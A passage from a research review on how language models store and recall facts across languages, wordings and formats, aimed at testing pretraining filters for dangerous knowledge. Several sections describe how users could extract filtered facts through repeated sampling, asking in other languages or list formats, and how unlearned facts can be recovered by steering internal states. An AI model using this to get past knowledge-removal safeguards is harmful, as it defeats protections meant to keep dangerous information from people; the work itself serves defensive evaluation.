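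Part of the benefit came from having extra text before the answer, whatever that text said. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. This is presumably because the extra text gives the model more steps of computation before it answers. The rest of the benefit came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. The researchers removed any of these facts that gave away the answer and supplied the others to the model with reasoning off, which recovered most of the improvement. However, a model that invents a related fact is more likely to get the final answer wrong.

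These results complicate the distinction between biased and unbiased error. A model may store a fact yet fail to produce it in 100 attempts, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer instead. The test of Piratla and colleagues would count this as a biased error, even though the fact isn't missing. Their method can therefore show that a fact is within reach but not that it is absent.

Models probably don't yet make full use of reasoning for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia-style questions and concluded that models don't do their best reasoning on such questions by default but can learn to do better with further training.

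### Going through other languages

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models work through a question in a different language before answering in the original one. One question, in Italian, was where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his law degree. Working in English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, which is wrong but a reasonable guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it could choose the language, it identified the name as Hispanic, switched to Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

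Their detailed results for ECLeKTic make it possible to separate the effect of changing language from that of simply doing more work:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| Going through English | 47.6% |
| Going through the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0% |
| Going through a language the model picks after considering where the fact comes from | 53.1% |
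| Thirteen attempts in the language of the question, combined | 50.6% |
| Thirteen attempts in languages the model picks, combined | 59.3% |

Thirteen attempts in the same language added 12.2 points to the direct answer's score, as expected if many errors came from low confidence. Letting the model pick the language added another 8.7 points. Thirteen attempts in one language therefore don't recover everything that a change of language does, and some facts seem to be easier to reach from one language than another.

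The last method reaches 81.7% if one correct answer among the thirteen is enough. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses, and thirteen attempts in the original language reach 71.6% by the same standard.

Changing language also helped with facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. On a set of questions about such facts, accuracy rose from 54.6% when the model answered directly to 70.4% when it considered the fact's origin and picked a language. The model had probably read many of these facts in the language of the question but still needed to change language to recall them. A wrong answer in one language is therefore poor evidence even that the model never read the fact in that language.

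### What this means for testing a filter

The score from a single attempt is closer to a lower limit on what a user could extract by asking repeatedly. If the error is unbiased, the right answer is the most common one, so a user who asks ten or twenty times can find it by counting answers, even without recognising it as correct.

A user with a translation tool can also ask in the source language, which gets around any failure of transfer. The user would first have to find out which language that is, and this would be harder for a dangerous fact than for the facts in ECLeKTic. An Argentine lawyer's name points to Spanish, but a laboratory method gives no such clue. But trying the same question in thirty languages takes a few minutes.

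A useful test would therefore ask each question many times, with reasoning on, in every language where the filter might have missed something, and with names in their original spelling. The developer knows the right answers and can count a fact as present if any way of asking produces it more often than guessing would. The developer could also adapt the storage test of Calderon and colleagues by cutting off filtered-out documents just before the unwanted fact and checking whether the model supplies it.

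None of these methods can recover a fact that the model never learned. In the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, built-in reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those it didn't appear to have stored. Some of the recoveries in the second group were probably guesses, or facts that the storage test had missed. A filter that removes every copy of a fact therefore still works, however cleverly a user asks. If the filter misses some copies, these methods can help a user retrieve what the model learned from them.

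## Why are some facts stored once and others separately for each language?

A model that has read a fact about Tobias Meister in both German and English may have stored it once and linked it to both languages, or stored it separately for each. The cause is hard to isolate in a commercial model because real languages differ in script, grammar, subject matter and amount of text all at once.

Several researchers have therefore invented languages that differ only in ways they choose, and trained small models on them from scratch.

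### Two languages made of random words

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models with about 2 million parameters on four types of fact about invented people: city of birth, year of birth, city of death and year of death. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates made of random words, usually with five templates for each type of fact. In one language, "Aaliyah Anderson Ramoss recib 58 citizenship An 1965 verlassen 1906" means that Aaliyah Anderson was born in 1906. The two languages shared no template words, but they used the same names for people, cities and years.

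The researchers wrote between 0% and 30% of the facts in both languages and the rest in only one. For each single-language fact, they held back at least one template in that language. They could then ask for the fact either in unfamiliar wording in the same language or in the other language.

All the models were right over 99% of the time in the language they had read the facts in, so their failures in the other language can't come from poor learning. Accuracy in that language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. One model transferred all the years but not all the cities.

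In the models that transferred badly, the problem appeared early in training. Blum and colleagues compared the models' internal states just before the city or year in each sentence. In a model with 8% of facts in both languages, the similarity between these states during an early phase depended mainly on whether the sentences were in the same language, whatever they stated. In a model with 30%, which went on to transfer perfectly, sentences that stated the same thing had similar states in both languages.

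### The language unification score

To put a number on this, Blum and colleagues define a language unification score:

unification score = average of [sim(*X*, *Y*) ÷ sim(*X*, *X*)]

For each fact, *X* and *Y* are the sets of internal states for sentences that state it in the first and second language. The function sim is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If two German sentences about Meister have a similarity of 0.9 and a German and an English sentence have a similarity of 0.45, the score for that fact is 0.5. The overall score is the average over facts that appear in both languages. A score of 1 means that sentences stating a fact in different languages are as similar as different wordings in the same language.

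Across training runs, the score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. A second version, based on how each sentence would change the model's parameters, correlated at 0.94. These correlations are partly due to the share of facts written in both languages. A larger share raised both the score and the accuracy, so the correlations alone don't prove that unified representations cause transfer. The score is still useful for prediction. In a test with 110 runs, choosing models by their score worked about as well as using a small set of cross-language questions.

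A model that has learned nothing scores about 1, because it treats all sentences alike. The researchers therefore multiply the score by accuracy within a language when choosing between stages of training.

### When the language gives away part of the answer

Blum and colleagues attribute separate storage to the order in which a model learns. Before it has learned where any particular person was born, it can lower its error by predicting common cities. If Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, recognising Spanish improves these predictions. The model then represents the language strongly from the start, and learns individual facts separately in each language.

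On this account, a model is more likely to store facts separately for each language when the language helps to predict the content (*informativeness*) and when the model can easily recognise the language (*extractability*).

Informativeness can be expressed as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the city *C* from knowing the language *L*:

*I*(*L*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *L*)

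*H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose there are only two cities, Madrid and Bern, and equal amounts of Spanish and German text. If 80% of births in the Spanish text and 20% of those in the German text are in Madrid, knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the birthplace by 0.28 bits, from 1 to 0.72. If both languages mention the two cities equally often, knowing the language doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

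To test whether informativeness matters, the researchers took a dataset with under 10% of its facts in both languages and made two larger versions of it. In the balanced version, they added facts so that each city and year became equally common in the two languages. In the imbalanced version, they added the same number of facts, but to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Models trained on the imbalanced version were consistently the worst at transferring facts. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

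This may be a reason not to rely too much on ECLeKTic when judging a filter for dangerous knowledge. Its questions concern local people and places, which a text's language helps to predict. The boiling point of a solvent has no such tie to a language, so technical facts might transfer more easily than the name of a German dubbing actor, though these experiments did not test technical facts.

### How easily the model can tell languages apart

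In the basic experiment, a single template word was enough to identify the language, because the tokenizer treated each word as one piece. To make the language harder to recognize, Blum and colleagues switched to a tokenizer that splits text into single characters, so the model had to read several letters to identify it. They then made it easier again by writing one language's templates in lower case and the other's in capitals.

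Transfer was best when all the templates were in lower case, whatever share of the facts appeared in both languages. The comparison with capitals is more informative because the sentences and the tokenizer were otherwise the same. However, using capitals also removed the letters the two languages had shared, and those letters might have helped the model in some other way.

Another result supports the explanation without involving shared letters. No two templates had any words in common, even within a language, so the model had to work out which templates belonged together. Transfer improved substantially when the researchers added more templates, which made this harder. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, made no difference.

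### Script, vocabulary and translated text

These two causes could explain several patterns in real models. A single letter is enough to identify Greek text but not Indonesian, which shares its alphabet with English and many other languages. This fits Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that script is the main predictor of failed transfer in large reasoning models.

It also fits Blum and colleagues' comparison of four open models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of tokens used in both by the number used in either. For facts from English, this overlap had an average correlation of 0.69 with how consistently the models answered, ranging from 0.43 to 0.85. But for facts from Japanese and Chinese, it explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Languages that share many tokens also tend to share a script and borrow each other's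 words, so these figures don't show which of the three matters.

The account also suggests that translated text helps a model transfer facts that are not in the translations. In the example with Madrid and Bern, if 30% of the births in each language's text appeared in both languages, divided evenly between the cities, Madrid's share in Spanish text would fall from 80% to 71%. The information that the language provides about the city would fall from 0.28 bits to 0.13. The language would then predict the city less well for every birth, including those that appear in only one language. If this carries over to large models, harmless translations in the training data could make it easier for a model to use a dangerous document that a filter missed in just one language.

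Cosma (2026), in *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, examined the tokenizer more closely, with 700 training runs on two invented languages. The languages shared a grammar and rules about which properties suit which things (a hiker can climb, but a table can't eat). Related words had a common stem, so "caqujna" became "nawcaqjna" in one language and "agcaqujna" in the other. Cosma kept a quarter of the property words in the less common language out of training and tested whether a model could still produce them for a suitable subject.

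Models with larger vocabularies generally did worse. A large vocabulary stores many words whole, whereas a small one cuts them into fragments that may occur in both languages. For each hidden word, Cosma measured the strongest overlap between its fragments and those of any word in the training text, and calls this overlap a tokenizer bridge. Average bridge strength correlated with a model's best performance (0.62). Training the tokenizer on equal amounts of both languages usually didn't help. Adding more text in the less common language helped more than making the two vocabularies more alike.

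A model can hardly produce a word it has never read except by assembling it from familiar fragments, so some link between fragments and success was inevitable. The test was also lenient, because each fragment only had to be among the model's top 10% of predictions. Passing it is more like recognising a foreign spelling of "Meister" than recalling whom he dubs. The benefit of short fragments is less clear in real languages, since the choice of tokenizer made no significant difference to transfer in von Rad and colleagues' models.

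### Languages with nothing in common

The invented languages of Blum and colleagues shared the names of people and cities, which the models could use to connect the languages. Gaber and colleagues removed this overlap by making a second copy of English in which every token had a new number. The two copies had the same grammar and split words into tokens in the same way, but a model had no direct sign that "river" in one meant the same as "river" in the other.

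Models transferred no invented facts between the copies. Reading a fact in one copy helped −2.6% as much as reading it in the other, which is zero apart from noise. The figure was −0.1% when both copies contained the same documents. In that case a document's language gave almost no information about its content, so making language uninformative is not enough to produce transfer.

The model had learned very similar structures for the two copies, much like the separately trained models of Zhou and colleagues, but it had not matched each word with its counterpart in the other copy. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share part of their representation, transfer rose from 8.6% with a fifth shared to 82.7% with half shared. Transfer reached 78.6% when matching tokens had the same starting values but were not forced to stay the same.

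They then tried a similar change with real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary while keeping Arabic grammar and word order. In the 360-million-parameter model, this raised the value of reading a fact in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same change to Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating the words gave −0.3%, and using a dictionary with its entries shuffled gave only 3.0%. A shared alphabet therefore did nothing by itself. In large models, the advantage of a shared script may come from names and related words that look alike in both languages.

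A model can learn similar representations for two languages that share no tokens. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) showed this in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* with a small model that did arithmetic in two languages, each with its own symbols for the numbers 0 to 112. The numbers wrapped around, so that 112 + 1 = 0. When the model learned only addition, its representations of the same number in the two languages were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. When it also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843.

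Addition alone doesn't reveal which symbols correspond. If someone replaces every number *x* with *kx*, every sum remains correct:

*ka* + *kb* = *k*(*a* + *b*)

With *k* = 2, a model could match each number in the first language with its double in the second, so 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, without ever making a mistake. It could also shift the numbers, so there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 consistent ways to match them. Subtraction identifies only zero, since *a* − *a* = 0 whatever the labels. The task of choosing the larger number fixes the order, which leaves only one way to match them. Properties also carried over better to the other language for the numbers that the task identified.

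Ordinary English contains far more relations between words than this arithmetic does, so a model should have matched the two copies of English easily. But Riemenschneider and Frank point out that a model may fail to find a match even when the data allow only one. Their model went through its training set 50,000 times. A language model reads most of its text far less often, which may be why it didn't match the copies of English, but neither experiment tested this.

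### What should model size do?

Blum and colleagues' theory doesn't clearly predict whether larger models will share more facts across languages. A larger model may recognise the language sooner, which favours separation, but it may also learn individual facts sooner, which leaves less time for separation to develop.

Most direct tests have found that model size has no effect. Blum and colleagues repeated their experiments with models a tenth and ten times the size, roughly 0.2 to 20 million parameters, and found no substantial difference. For the two copies of English, the value of reading a fact in the other copy was −1.5% with 7 billion parameters, about the same as with 360 million. The exception is English and Arabic, where the larger model scored 5.9% and the smaller one 0.9%. Gaber and colleagues conclude that size weakens the separation between languages but leaves most of it in place.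 When English words replaced the Arabic ones, the two sizes scored almost the same, at 12.6% and 12.5%.

Everything beyond these tests is conjecture. The growth in shared features that Lindsey and colleagues reported could come from training data rather than model size, since larger models are usually trained on more text. More text usually brings more translations and more ways of wording each fact, both of which helped in the invented languages. For a developer building a filter, the result would be the same either way.

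There are also reasons to expect less sharing in larger models. They often have larger vocabularies, which make languages easier to recognise. Lim and colleagues suggest that they may also have room to store a fact separately in every language.

### Finding a fact inside a large model

Tests on invented languages can't show how a large commercial model stores a real fact. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for facts inside two such models, with 106 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, 8 out of 128 in these models.

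The researchers asked factual questions in many languages and kept those that a model answered correctly in only some languages. Of 383 ECLeKTic questions, the larger model answered 202 correctly in only some languages, 172 in none and 9 in all. For each question they kept, they looked for experts that the model relied on more in the languages where it succeeded. They left out the first and last layers and any experts that were active for many different questions, since these probably handle language or style rather than a particular fact.

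They then switched off the experts they had found, about 20 out of 6,000, and asked the questions again. In over 40% of cases, the model no longer gave the right answer. This suggests that the model often uses the same small set of experts to recall a fact in different languages, and that it can answer wrongly because the router sends the question to other experts.

But the method looks only for experts that the successful languages have in common, so it can't detect separate copies. Nearly 60% of the answers survived, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that models store knowledge redundantly and spread it widely. Perhaps the experts help the model recognise a name rather than store the fact about it. Some wrong answers must also have been bad luck on a single attempt, which makes the comparison between languages less reliable.

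### Deleting a fact in one language

Unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, offers another test of how a model stores facts. Unlearning a fact with English examples should remove it in every language if the model stores it once, but only in English if the model stores it separately for each language.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught nine models about invented authors in six languages each. They then removed some of these facts using one, three or all six of the languages. They stopped as soon as the right answers had become nearly as unlikely, in the languages used for removal, as in a model that had never learned the facts. A second language model judged what the answers gave away:

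| Languages used for removal | Answers disclosing the whole fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

After the facts were removed in English alone, the models still output more than half of them, which is strong evidence that the languages don't all depend equally on a single store. Removing the facts in all six languages worked much better, but the models also produced more than five times as much gibberish, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the models.

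Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, recent facts in ten languages, then removed them in one language at a time. Before removal, the model gave exactly the right answer 70% of the time. Afterwards, it did so only 1–7% of the time in the nine other languages, depending on the removal method. A model that had never learned the facts scored 7%, so the forgetting appears to have spread almost completely to the other languages.

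However, the model also lost facts it should have kept. The researchers paired each subject with a similar one, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, and tried to remove only facts about the first. Even with the method that best preserved facts about the second, accuracy on those facts in the other languages fell from 70% to 32%. Accuracy on the facts meant for removal fell by 63 points with that method, so more than half of the apparent spread could be general damage. Skow and colleagues limited such damage by stopping early, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

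Forgetting also spread more easily in some directions than in others. Shao and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers overlapped with the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one method, the overlap in English was still 0.519 after they removed facts in Bengali, but the overlap in Bengali was only 0.009 after they removed facts in English. If both languages used one store in the same way, it shouldn't matter much which language was used for the removal. Perhaps the model reaches facts in Bengali partly through connections built for English, but the experiment did not test this.

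Both studies taught each fact in several languages because a model taught a fact in only one language seldom answers correctly in the others, which leaves little for it to forget there. But teaching a fact six times may itself create six stores. These results therefore show how separately a model stores facts it has read in several languages, but not whether it could use a fact in English after reading it only in a missed Turkish document.

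### Deleting a fact the model learned in one language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, come closer to that situation. They taught a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters about invented authors in one language, removed some of the facts using the same or a different language, and asked about them in the language in which they had taught them. The table gives accuracy before removal and the change in percentage points afterwards:

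| Taught and tested in | Before | Removed in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Removing facts in English lowered the model's score on facts taught in German by 41 points, even though the model could rarely give those facts in English beforehand. The model must therefore handle these facts in partly the same way in English and German. Removing facts in German lowered the score on facts taught in English by only 17 points, and removal in other languages did not affect facts taught in Chinese.

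Removing a fact in one language could also affect other languages in the same script even if they don't share a stored copy of the fact. The removal method trained the model to say it didn't know when asked about certain authors. English, German and Turkish generally write a foreign author's name in the same letters, so the model could have learned to give that response whenever the name appears, in any of the three languages.

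In another version of the experiment, Skow and colleagues taught and removed facts in a single language, using 81 models covering 27 languages. Before removal, teaching a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average in the language used for teaching, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. When only the question was in another language, the rise was 0.47. This suggests that the models often recognised a translated question but couldn't express the answer in the new language. The measure favours memorised sentences, though, because the model sees the earlier words of the right answer while being scored on the later ones.

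Removing the facts in the taught language then eliminated between 64% and all of what the other languages had gained, depending on the method. So forgetting does spread when there was only one source. But it spread unevenly, and the language that kept the most still had between 26% and 75% of its gain.

Low leakage in other languages can also mean that the models knew few of the facts in those languages to begin with. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), translated questions revealed facts after removal in only 33 of 1,116 cases (2.95%), and never in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Without a figure from before the removal, this doesn't show that forgetting spread between languages. The removal method also matters. *μ²-Bench* (2026) tested a method designed for several languages, and the method's average lead over the strongest alternative was nearly twice as large in languages left out of the removal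 as in those used for it.

A more basic problem with using unlearning to study storage is that current methods often hide a fact instead of erasing it. When Skow and colleagues removed facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in ordinary Hindi script, it only fell from 0.984 to 0.955. A model seems unlikely to store a fact twice for one language, so the removal probably stopped the model from answering in Latin letters without erasing the fact.

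Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn internal representations into words of a particular language, and left the shared representations in earlier layers largely intact. They recovered about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma 2 by adding a single correction to the model's internal state as it answered. A fact that survives in Korean after removal in English could therefore still be stored only once, with unlearning having blocked access to it only in English. This also means that if a developer's filter misses some documents, unlearning their contents later is a poor substitute for finding them before training, especially if users can download the model and apply such a correction themselves.

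## Does a fact learned in one wording or format come back in another?

A model that has read a fact in a sentence may fail to produce it as the answer to a quiz question or as an entry in a list, even in the same language. Transfer between wordings or formats is easier to study than transfer between languages, because a researcher can change a few words while keeping the script and most of the vocabulary the same.

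### Questions that depart from the memorised sentence

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained a small model called RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, to memorise where 100,000 people were born. Every sentence had the same pattern, "S was born in O". The model also memorised where each person died, so it couldn't succeed just by linking a person to a single place. They then asked for the birthplaces in other ways, without training the model on the new wordings:

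| Request | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The memorised sentence | 98% |
| The same with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| The same with an exclamation mark added | 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Other wordings, such as dates in parentheses or a distracting mention of death | 3–13% |

The model recalled facts less accurately when its representation of a wording was further from that of the original sentence (a correlation of −0.68 between distance and accuracy). Training on a few examples recovered much of the lost accuracy for wordings close to the original, where 5 to 50 were enough, but the most distant wordings took up to 500. A model of the same design that had not been trained on ordinary text beforehand did much worse, and its accuracy on the most distant wordings stayed at 1–4% even after 500 examples. How well a model can use a fact therefore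 depends partly on what it was trained on before it learned the fact.

### Why varied wordings help

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give a person's date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers then trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

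When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and orders, it answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed with single biographies, although it was trained on each one 1,350 times.

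To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned something like "a person born on this date in Princeton who studied at MIT works for Meta". The key for retrieving the employer was the whole preceding text, which a question that mentions only the person doesn't reproduce. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, because the name had become the key.

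Two further results are relevant to filtering. Adding French translations of the English biographies raised accuracy to about 40%. A translation that a filter misses may therefore make a fact easier to use in English, as well as giving the model another chance to memorise it. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the others too. The web describes well-known people and things in many wordings, so a model trained on it has probably learned to attach facts to names, and may do the same with a fact it reads in only one wording. Filtering out dangerous text does not remove this general tendency.

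Later experiments with larger, already pretrained models had similar results. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters scored over 38 percentage points higher on fact recall when they read statements and questions mixed together than when they read all the statements first. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught facts to Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by repeating a statement. The models' answers were often roughly right but not exact, so accuracy was 26–28 points higher under lenient marking than strict marking. The larger model had the same problem. Varied prompts made the models better at applying a fact, even when none of the prompts showed it being applied.

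### Facts learned in one order

Varied wording does not help a model recall a fact in the opposite order if every version mentions things in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When given these descriptions in new words and asked for the name, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was right 96.7% of the time. For people whose names had always come before the description, it never answered this kind of question correctly. Neither it nor the smaller models gave the right name a higher probability than a random one.

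GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with facts it had learned in its normal training. In a test based on 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent in 79% of cases. When the researchers gave it the parents it had named and asked for their famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. A likely reason is that most texts mention the celebrity first. GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, but older models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

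This matches what Grosse and colleagues saw with the president of Astrobia, whose name had little influence when it came before his office in the training text. It may also explain some failures on ECLeKTic. The German article about Tobias Meister probably names him well before it mentions Pitt, so a model could fail on the Korean question because of order as well as language.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in order, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that such remedies give a model a single version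 of a fact that it can use in both directions. The model had to practise predicting the thing that normally comes first, and its internal representations suggested that it had stored the two directions separately, much as a model may store a fact separately for each language.

The reversal curse offers only limited protection to someone relying on a filter. If the filter misses a list of Meister's roles, the list might not help a model say who dubs Pitt, but it would help the model answer a question about Meister. Instructions for making something usually name the product before the steps, and a person who wants them would also name the product and ask for the steps.

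### Practice with a way of asking

When a model fails to answer a reworded question, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to retrieve facts when asked in that wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations with an experiment. They call each way of asking for a fact a request form, such as an unfinished sentence ("The capital of X is") or a list entry ("- Capital of X:").

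Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, and invented countries with invented capitals. Training had two stages:

1. One copy of the model learned 1,000 capitals from plain statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy learned the same capitals from statements and four other forms: a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital.
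2. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from exactly the same text, in which every fact was a plain statement. They read each fact about eleven times, scattered among unrelated Wikipedia text.

Since the second stage was identical, any difference in how well the two copies retrieve the new capitals must come from the first. The table shows how often each copy gave exactly the right answer for 300 of the new capitals, averaged over eight repetitions of the experiment:

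| Request for a new capital | Practised statements only | Practised five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well, as far as the researchers could measure. But the copy trained only on statements could not give any of them as a list entry, while the other copy gave nearly all of them.

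More training on the new facts made no difference. When the researchers trained the first copy four times as long in the second stage, its score on the list form stayed at 0.0% in all eight repetitions. Slower, gentler training didn't help either. What helped was practice with other facts, and those facts did not even have to be true:

| First-stage practice | - Capital of X: | The capital of X: |
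|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Correct capitals in five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

In the third row, the researchers paired every country with another country's capital. A model can't learn any true capitals from this, but it can learn how to continue a line that ends in a colon. This version also used only the labelled-entry form and a different amount of text, so we can't conclude from its lower scores that false answers make practice less useful.

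The model needed very little practice with the different forms. In another version, the researchers skipped the first-stage practice and wrote a few of the new facts in all five forms. When they did this for 1% of the facts, the model gave 12.2% of the *other* new capitals as list entries. With 5% it gave 38.1%, and with 20% it gave 74.4%. When they instead gave 5% of the facts extra wordings that were all full statements, it gave only 0.3%. So varied wordings help less if they all lead up to the answer in the same way.

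The gap between 0.0% and 97.7% was measured on the list form, which differs from one of the practised forms only by a hyphen at the start. Practice helped much less with "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which resemble the practised forms less. Practice with a form therefore carried over easily to new facts, and even to a different kind of fact, but not very far to new forms. The last few words of the request mattered most. When the researchers changed the colon in the list entry to "is", the copy that had practised only statements went from 0.0% to 94.8%, while putting thirty tokens of unrelated text in front of the request changed almost nothing.

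### The internal state just before the answer

Because the end of a request matters so much, Jang and colleagues studied the "context state", their name for the model's internal state at the last position before the answer. They ran the failing list request, replaced its context state in one of the early layers with the one from the successful statement, and let the model continue. Accuracy on the list request rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size into the list request had no effect.

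The inserted state did not need to contain the answer. A state from a request about a different country's capital worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a request about a currency (94.6%). Jang and colleagues could get most of the effect by shifting the state in a single direction. Let *h*<sub>is</sub> be the state at the end of "The value of X is" and *h*<sub>colon</sub> the state at the end of "The value of X:". The direction is

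*d* = average of (*h*<sub>is</sub> − *h*<sub>colon</sub>)

and the shifted state is

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × *d* ÷ |*d*|

where |*d*| is the length of *d*, and *c* sets the size of the shift. The sentences used to find *d* mention neither capitals nor currencies. Adding the shift still raised accuracy on the list form from 0.0% to 92.1%.

The researchers also changed the context state while the model was learning. As the model read the usual statements about new capitals, they shifted its state just before each answer towards the one that another request form would produce. They then tested the model without shifting its state. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute any of the shifts, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. Random shifts of the same size raised it only to 10.0%. The effect was less specific in Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), where accuracy rose from 48.2% to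 99.3%, but random shifts also raised it to 72.2%.

These results suggest that a model links an answer partly to the internal state it was in when it read the answer. If earlier practice has made the states for a statement and a list entry similar, the same link works for both. Without that practice, the two states diverge in the later layers, and the list entry does not bring up the answer. Blum and colleagues found something similar with invented languages, where facts transferred only if sentences in both languages put the model in similar states.

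In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that models represent a question separately from its answer. They asked which continent a country is in, with answers in the form of nouns, adjectives or codes. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, they took the difference between the internal states for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the part that distinguished the continents. Reversing the rest in the right layers still changed both the model's answer and the continent that later layers represented. But the pattern varied between model families, and in Llama they found no sustained range of layers with this effect. Jang and colleagues' account of Pythia may therefore not apply in the same way to every model.

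### What this implies for models trained on the web

A commercial model has read many lists, quizzes, forms and tables in pretraining. If practice with these formats carries over from one kind of fact to another, and even false answers provide that practice, then the model also learns from harmless text how to retrieve dangerous facts. A filter that removed every list of dangerous facts would leave millions of lists about capitals, films and football clubs, so the model could still produce a dangerous fact as a list entry if the filter missed a single prose sentence stating it.

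The evidence only partly supports this inference. Pythia had also been pretrained on a large collection of web text, books and code, yet after a first stage of training on plain statements it failed completely on the list form. That first stage may have weakened patterns it had learned earlier. After the same training, Qwen 2.5, a newer model pretrained on far more text, gave 60.3% of the new capitals as list entries, while Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave 4.8%. The difference may come from the pretraining text, but the models differ in other ways too.

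The Pythia family also allows a small test of model size, since its models read the same text in pretraining. Jang and colleagues taught five kinds of fact to two of them. These are the scores on the list form after practice with statements only:

| Kind of fact | 410 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| Currency | 0.4% | 25.6% |
| Population | 3.8% | 24.8% |
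| Founder | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Year of birth | 34.4% | 68.5% |

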